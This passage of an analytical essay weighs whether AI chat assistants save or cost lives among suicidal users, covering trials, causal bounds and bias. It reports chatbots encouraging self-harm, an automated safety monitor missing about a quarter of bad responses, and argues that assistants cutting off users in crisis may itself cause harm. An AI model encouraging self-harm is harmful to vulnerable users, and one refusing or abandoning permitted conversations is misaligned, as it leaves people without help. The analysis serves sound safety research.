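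An ethics committee should approve the trial, and an independent board should monitor it under stopping rules written beforehand. Repeated checks of the results raise the chance of a false alarm. If there is no real difference, five equally spaced checks at the usual 5% significance threshold have about a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result. The rules should therefore set a stricter threshold for each check, and they can reasonably require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. Deaths accumulate too slowly to be the only warning sign, so the board also needs to see suicide attempts and dangerous replies from the assistant.

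Automatic monitors can help find those replies, but they still miss too many. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested one on 100 invented conversations. It recognised every user who expressed thoughts of self-harm, but missed about a quarter of the conversations in which the chatbot responded badly to such thoughts. Missing a bad response matters more for a stopping rule than missing a user's thoughts of self-harm, so human reviewers should also read a random sample of conversations from each group.

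Counting suicide attempts and deaths requires matching accounts to hospital and death records. An outside body could hold the identifying details, do the matching and return only totals for each group, so the company would not learn which users had died. Missing some deaths would reduce the trial's power but would not bias the comparison much if it happened equally in both groups. Giving each group its own link to a crisis line would let researchers count contacts without names, although it would miss people who dialled the number themselves.

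It is wrong to withhold a safeguard from someone who may be suicidal if there is good evidence that the safeguard works. No trial should remove crisis numbers altogether or restore a model known to encourage suicide. But many safeguards lack such evidence, and some could do harm. For example, repeating a referral after every message might wear down a person's reluctance to seek help, or it might make them close the app. A company that imposes this rule on all its users is also experimenting on them, but without a comparison group that could reveal a mistake.

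This reply does not excuse a company from asking for consent, and it holds only if the company publishes the result. A company that tests two crisis responses and withholds an unwelcome finding has exposed its users to the risk without letting anyone else learn from it. Registering the trial and its main outcome before assigning the first user would make such a finding harder to hide.

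## Combining the evidence into a net estimate

A randomised trial large enough to count deaths would measure an assistant's net effect on deaths, but not how many it caused or how many it averted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a perfect trial finds that 3,000 of a million users die by suicide in a year with the assistant, and 3,300 would die without it. The net effect is 300 fewer deaths. The assistant may have caused no deaths and averted 300, or it may have caused all 3,000 deaths that occurred with it and averted 3,300 others. The trial's results would be the same in both cases, because nobody is observed both with and without the assistant. They show only that the assistant caused between 0 and 3,000 deaths and averted 300 more than it caused.

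### Narrowing the bounds

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest bounds that such data can support. Write p₁(x) for the risk of death with the assistant among people of type x, and p₀(x) for their risk without it. The type can be anything recorded beforehand, such as age or diagnosis. The share of users whose death the assistant caused is then

at least the average of max(0, p₁(x) − p₀(x))

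at most the average of min(p₁(x), 1 − p₀(x))

Subgroup results can raise the lower bound. Suppose the million users include 100,000 minors, of whom 500 die with the assistant and 300 would die without it. Of the 900,000 adults, 2,500 die with it and 3,000 would die without it. The totals are the same as before, but now the assistant must have caused at least 200 deaths among minors and averted at least 500 among adults. Two groups are enough to reach the best possible bound, according to *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025). The right two are hard to find in practice, because the people whose risk the assistant raises may not share an obvious trait like age.

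The upper bound is much harder to lower when the outcome is rare. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) gives an example in which 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it. The trial alone shows that the treatment harms at most 21% of patients. Adding records of what patients chose for themselves, and how they fared, reduces this to 16%. Such records would not help with suicide, because they lower the bound only if some group's risks with and without the assistant add up to more than 100%, and no group of users has risks anywhere near that high. The upper bound therefore stays at 3,000 however finely researchers divide the users.

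Watson and Beckers reduce the figure to 11.5% by assuming that the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of recovery. The equivalent assumption for an assistant would be that it never raises anyone's risk of suicide, which is the point in dispute.

Chat logs could support a more reasonable assumption. If 2,400 of the 3,000 people who died had used the assistant only for things like recipes and spreadsheets, an analyst might assume that it caused none of those deaths. The assistant would then have caused at most 600 deaths and averted at most 900. These limits are much tighter, but they depend on the assumption as much as on the logs. The assumption could be wrong, because someone who spends every evening chatting about television may be losing touch with friends without ever mentioning distress.

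Some researchers believe that trials reveal more than these bounds. In *A Model of a Randomized Experiment*, Kowalski (2019) re-analysed PROWESS, a trial of a sepsis drug that reduced deaths overall, and estimated that the drug killed two participants for every three it saved. Kowalski replaced that analysis with a more cautious method in a later paper, *Counting Defiers* (2019). If a drug appeared to save at least 40 of 100 people in a hypothetical trial, this method would give 95% confidence that the drug would kill at least three. The method relies on how chance divides a fixed group of participants. It would probably reveal little about an outcome that affects three people in 1,000.

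Without a trial or further assumptions, even the direction of the effect is unknown. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) shows that when people choose their own treatment, the bounds on the average effect always include zero. A company that linked every account to a death record would still face this problem.

### A simple model

Until someone runs a trial of that size, an estimate has to be built from separate inputs. The simplest useful model has three:

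Net deaths = people exposed × baseline risk × (relative risk − 1)

The people exposed are those who discuss suicidal thoughts with an assistant during the year. The baseline risk is the share of them who would die by suicide without the assistant. The relative risk is their risk with the assistant divided by their risk without it, so a value below 1 means the assistant saves lives on balance.

If 10 million people are exposed and the baseline risk is 0.3%, the expected number of deaths is 30,000. A relative risk of 0.95 would mean 1,500 fewer deaths, and one of 1.05 would mean 1,500 more. A 5% change in risk is small by medical standards, and no study so far could have detected it.

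The inputs can come from different sources. Company data can give the number of people exposed, although OpenAI's weekly figure is compatible with anything from about 1 million to 62 million people a year. Health records can give the baseline risk. For example, *Risk of Suicide Attempt and Suicide Death* (Simon, Coleman and colleagues, 2016) followed patients in four US health systems for two years after they answered a question about thoughts of death or self-harm. Those records predate today's chat assistants, so they describe risk without them. But the patients were already in contact with care, and many people who confide in a chatbot are not.

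Only a trial or a very good comparison can supply the relative risk, and only against a stated alternative.

### Which unknown matters most

Each input needs a range, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* offers a convenient way to set one. The analyst picks a middle value and an uncertainty factor, and assumes a 95% chance that the true value lies between the middle value divided by the factor and the middle value multiplied by it. The table uses invented uncertainty factors and changes one input at a time, holding the others at 10 million people, 0.3% and 0.95.

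| Input | Factor | Range | Net deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 3 | 3.3 million to 30 million | 500 to 4,500 fewer |
| Baseline risk | 3 | 0.1% to 0.9% | 500 to 4,500 fewer |
| Relative risk | 1.2 | 0.79 to 1.14 | 6,300 fewer to 4,200 more |

Although the relative risk has by far the narrowest range of any input, it affects the net estimate most and is the only input that can switch it between net harm and net benefit. Each 0.01 change in relative risk changes the estimate by 300 deaths.

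To vary all three inputs together, an analyst draws a random value for each from its range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. With these ranges, 95% of the results fall between about 14,000 fewer deaths and 6,500 more, and about 29% show more deaths. Learning the exact number of people exposed would narrow the 95% range but leave the 29% unchanged. Better company data on exposure would therefore improve estimates of the size of the effect without showing whether assistants help or harm.

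The analyst should also check whether the inputs are plausible together. Thirty million people at a risk of 0.9% would mean 270,000 expected suicides, but the world average rate would give only about 81,000 a year among all of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The highest values for exposure and baseline risk are therefore very unlikely to both be true, and the range of 14,000 fewer to 6,500 more is too wide at both ends.

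A single relative risk can hide a serious problem if the people at highest risk respond to chatbots differently from other users. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, a 2026 survey of 202 people with recent mental health problems, those with suicidal ideation in the past year reported more chatbot behaviour that facilitated harm and more reliance on chatbots. The survey covers reported experiences rather than deaths, but it gives a good reason to model these groups separately.

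| Group (invented figures) | People | Baseline risk | Relative risk | Net deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 9 million | 0.1% | 0.90 | 900 fewer |
| Higher risk | 1 million | 2.1% | 1.05 | 1,050 more |
| Total | 10 million | 0.3% | – | 150 more |

In this example, the assistant lowers the risk for nine in ten users but increases the total number of deaths. Most chatbot trials have excluded suicidal people, and a trial that did so here would measure only the benefit.

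### Why the reported cases fit either answer

Reports of deaths can also feed into the model, but only after a correction for the deaths nobody reported and for those the assistant did not cause:

Deaths caused = reported deaths × share the assistant caused ÷ share of caused deaths that are reported

Suppose 40 deaths linked to a chat assistant are reported in a year. If the assistant caused 5% of them, and a fifth of the deaths it causes are reported, it caused 10 deaths. If it caused half of them, and only one in 200 of the deaths it causes is reported, it caused 4,000. Nobody has measured either share, so both figures are plausible. The *Pragmatic classification framework* recommends giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and this one spans a factor of 400.

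The framework also treats the number of recorded cases as a minimum for the true harm. That works for harmful conversations, which the framework was designed to measure, but not for deaths the assistant caused. In the first calculation, the true number of such deaths is 10, well below the 40 reports.

The press review and the California lawsuits have each produced on the order of tens of reported cases, a number compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm. The figures below are invented.

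| | Saves lives on balance | Costs lives on balance |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths caused | 500 | 2,000 |
| Deaths averted | 2,000 | 500 |
| Net deaths | 1,500 fewer | 1,500 more |
| Share of caused deaths reported | 8% | 2% |
| Reported deaths | 40 | 40 |

The same 40 reports could arise even if the assistant had no effect on anyone. With 30,000 expected deaths among the people exposed, there would be 40 reports if one family in 750 found the conversations and blamed them for the death. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* makes the related argument that people wrongly blamed cyberbullying and then social media for suicides before they blamed AI. This is a good reason for caution about individual cases, but past mistakes about other technologies are not evidence that chatbots are harmless.

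### Why biases do not cancel

Averaging estimates from the press reports, surveys and comparisons reduces random error, but it does not necessarily remove bias. The combined estimate is still off by the average of the individual biases, which need not be zero.

Suppose the true relative risk is 0.95. A comparison of users with non-users gives 3.0, because people in crisis seek out chatbots, and a survey of satisfied users implies 0.5. The two estimates average 1.75, far above the true value. Collecting ten times as much data of both kinds would only narrow the interval around 1.75. Weighting the studies by size could increase the error, since the largest datasets are often the ones people choose to join.

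Sources that share a bias can look like independent confirmation, as when a lawsuit, a news article and a database entry all describe the same death.

The *Pragmatic classification framework* points out that a stable bias cancels when an analyst compares two periods. If reports always capture 2% of caused deaths, a doubling of reports means a doubling of deaths. However, publicity makes a stable reporting rate unlikely. Whether assistants save lives on balance also depends on how many deaths they avert, so a trend in caused deaths, such as a fall from 2,000 to 1,000, would not be enough to answer that question.

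A better approach is to combine sources that measure different inputs and keep rival estimates of the same input separate. Each estimate of the relative risk should have its own correction for bias, with a range wide enough to reflect how little is known about that bias. Agreement between two studies with opposite biases is then far stronger evidence than agreement between two with the same bias. A user survey and a lawsuit count cannot corroborate each other in this way, because neither estimates a relative risk.

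### Does an averted death offset a caused one?

Even a precise estimate would leave a disagreement about values. The net effect counts a caused death and an averted one equally. Some researchers would give the caused death more weight, in line with the medical principle "first, do no harm". Watson and Beckers write this as a rule, which in terms of deaths is to accept a treatment only if

deaths averted > (1 + λ) × deaths caused

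where λ measures the extra weight. At λ = 0 the rule simply compares totals. At λ = 2, each caused death counts as much as three averted ones.

The best argument for giving extra weight to the deaths an assistant causes is that the people who die are not the people who are saved. A family whose daughter died because of an assistant gains nothing from a stranger's survival, and the daughter never agreed to take the risk for that stranger's sake. Kallus argues on similar grounds that a change with no average effect cannot be called harmless, since it may hurt many people while helping as many others. In *Personalized Decision Making* (2022), Mueller and Pearl also argue that decisions should consider the probability of harm separately from the average effect.

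The best argument for weighing deaths caused and deaths prevented equally is that more people will in general die if policymakers weigh caused deaths more heavily, as Sarvet and Stensrud show in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (2023). They also object that nobody can check whether such a policy worked, because nobody learns which patients a treatment harmed and which it saved. Dawid and Senn make the same objection in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023). With more than two options, comparing them in pairs by the harm they cause can also produce a circular ranking, in which none comes out best. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) shows this for tuberculosis treatment, and the same could happen when comparing an assistant, a search engine and a crisis line.

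In the million-user example, the trial alone shows that 300 fewer people die with the assistant and that it caused at most 3,000 deaths. That is enough to accept the assistant if a caused death is given less than 1.1 times the weight of an averted one. At a weight of three, which Dawid and Senn use to illustrate the rule they reject, the assistant must have caused fewer than 150 deaths to be accepted. The trial alone cannot show this, and the subgroup results show that the assistant caused at least 200, so the rule would reject an assistant that saves 300 lives on balance.

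Equal weight is the more defensible choice as long as nobody can tell in advance who will be harmed. Each user then faces a lower risk with the assistant than without it, and so has a good reason to accept the assistant. People in a group whose risk is known to rise don't have that reason. Sarvet and Stensrud describe a definition that fits this distinction, in which a treatment harms a patient if it worsens the expected outcome for people with the same known characteristics. By that definition, the assistant in the example harms minors but not adults.

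### Should minors count separately?

In the example, withdrawing the assistant from minors alone would prevent 200 more deaths, provided those minors then did as well as the trial's comparison group. This option would not be visible in a single total, so there is a strong case for a separate estimate for minors even if every death is given the same weight.

Another argument for stricter treatment is that children cannot consent to a risk as adults can, and companies decide what safeguards they get. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a US survey in which younger adolescents were more likely than older ones to report that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Antidepressant risk is also higher at younger ages.

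A 16-year-old whose life an assistant saved matters as much as one who died. Some young people may have nobody else to confide in, and a rule that counted deaths among minors but not deaths averted would ignore them. Minors therefore need their own net estimate, and the evidence does not yet justify assuming that it would show harm.

### Does a positive net effect excuse a preventable failure?

A company might argue that its assistant saves far more people than it harms, and that punishing the company for rare failures would lead it to make the assistant refuse all conversations about suicide. This argument has some force, because if fear of lawsuits made the assistant useless to people in crisis, the deaths it now prevents would happen and would never come before a court.

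A positive net effect is a good reason to keep an assistant available, but it is no reason to leave it unrepaired. To decide whether to repair it, we should compare it with the repaired version rather than with no assistant. Suppose an assistant averts 300 deaths compared with no assistant, and a cheap repair would raise this to 350. Without the repair, 50 more people would die.

The argument is stronger when the fix also has a downside. Stopping all conversations about farewell notes might prevent some deaths but drive other users away, so the company would have to compare the overall effects of the two versions. It should not be allowed to assume that users would leave without testing it.

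Under the "but for" test in US malpractice law, as Sarvet and Stensrud describe it, a provider is liable if the bad outcome would not have happened without the provider's actions. On one strict reading, even a high probability that this is true is not enough to establish liability. Because the test concerns a single outcome, a company could be liable for one death even if its assistant saves many lives, or escape liability for a death even if its assistant causes more deaths than it prevents.

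### Is restriction safe by default?

Those who would restrict assistants until they are proven safe can point to drug law, which doesn't let companies sell a new medicine while they find out whether it kills people. Users in crisis are also poorly placed to judge the risk. Restricting assistants by default would give companies a reason to run the missing trials, since they would have to pay for the evidence to keep their users.

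The argument against restriction is that it can also cause deaths. Saltz and Leibowicz write that an assistant that cuts off a conversation effectively abandons a user in crisis, and that this may count as harm. Speaking of Suicide describes a chance to reach far more people than conventional mental health services can. In the model, removing the assistant leads to 1,500 more deaths if the relative risk is 0.95 and 1,500 fewer if it is 1.05.

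How "first, do no harm" applies here depends on what counts as an action. Under the rule that gives extra weight to caused deaths, withholding the product is the default, which made sense before chat assistants existed. Now that millions of people confide in them, withdrawing them is the action, and the resulting deaths would count as caused. In the million-user example, a ban would cause between 300 and 3,300 deaths and avert between 0 and 3,000, so someone who gives caused deaths extra weight would have to oppose it.

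Neither restricting chat assistants nor leaving them as they are is therefore safe by default. The sensible choice depends on the particular restriction, because an age limit, a change to one kind of reply and a total ban affect different people.

### How drug regulators weigh the two sides

Drug regulators must weigh benefit against harm for every new medicine. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains that because all drugs can have adverse effects, showing that a drug is safe means showing that its benefits outweigh its risks. The agency judges each drug individually, considering how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how uncertain the evidence is and whether anything can reduce the risk. It doesn't calculate a net number of deaths or publish a value of λ.

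Several of these considerations carry over to chat assistants.

| FDA consideration | What it would mean for a chat assistant |
|---|---|
| More risk may be acceptable when no other treatment exists | The alternative matters, and for some users it is telling nobody |
| Benefits may outweigh risks in one subpopulation only | Separate estimates for minors and for people already in crisis |
| A lower dose may keep the benefit with less risk | Limits on long conversations, if tests show that they help |
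| Patients may be able to tell early whether a drug helps, and stop if it doesn't | Weak protection, because feeling helped is a poor guide to suicide risk |
| Warnings and other measures can manage the risk | Changes to replies, crisis referrals and human review |

The FDA judges the intended population as a whole, and may refuse a drug whose risks some patients would accept. It is more likely to approve such a drug if doctors can identify the patients who are likely to benefit most. This is close to giving deaths equal weight within a group while looking hard for groups that fare worse. Even when the benefits outweigh the risks, the FDA can require the company to add a boxed warning, carry out further studies or run a programme to manage the risk.

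Drug companies must provide substantial evidence of benefit before regulators weigh the benefit against the harm, but the makers of general assistants have never had to show that their products help people in crisis. A regulator that applied the drug standard today would probably refuse approval because nobody has established the benefit, without having found that the harm is greater. Unlike refusing a new drug, this would take away something people already rely on, and nobody has measured what effect that would have.
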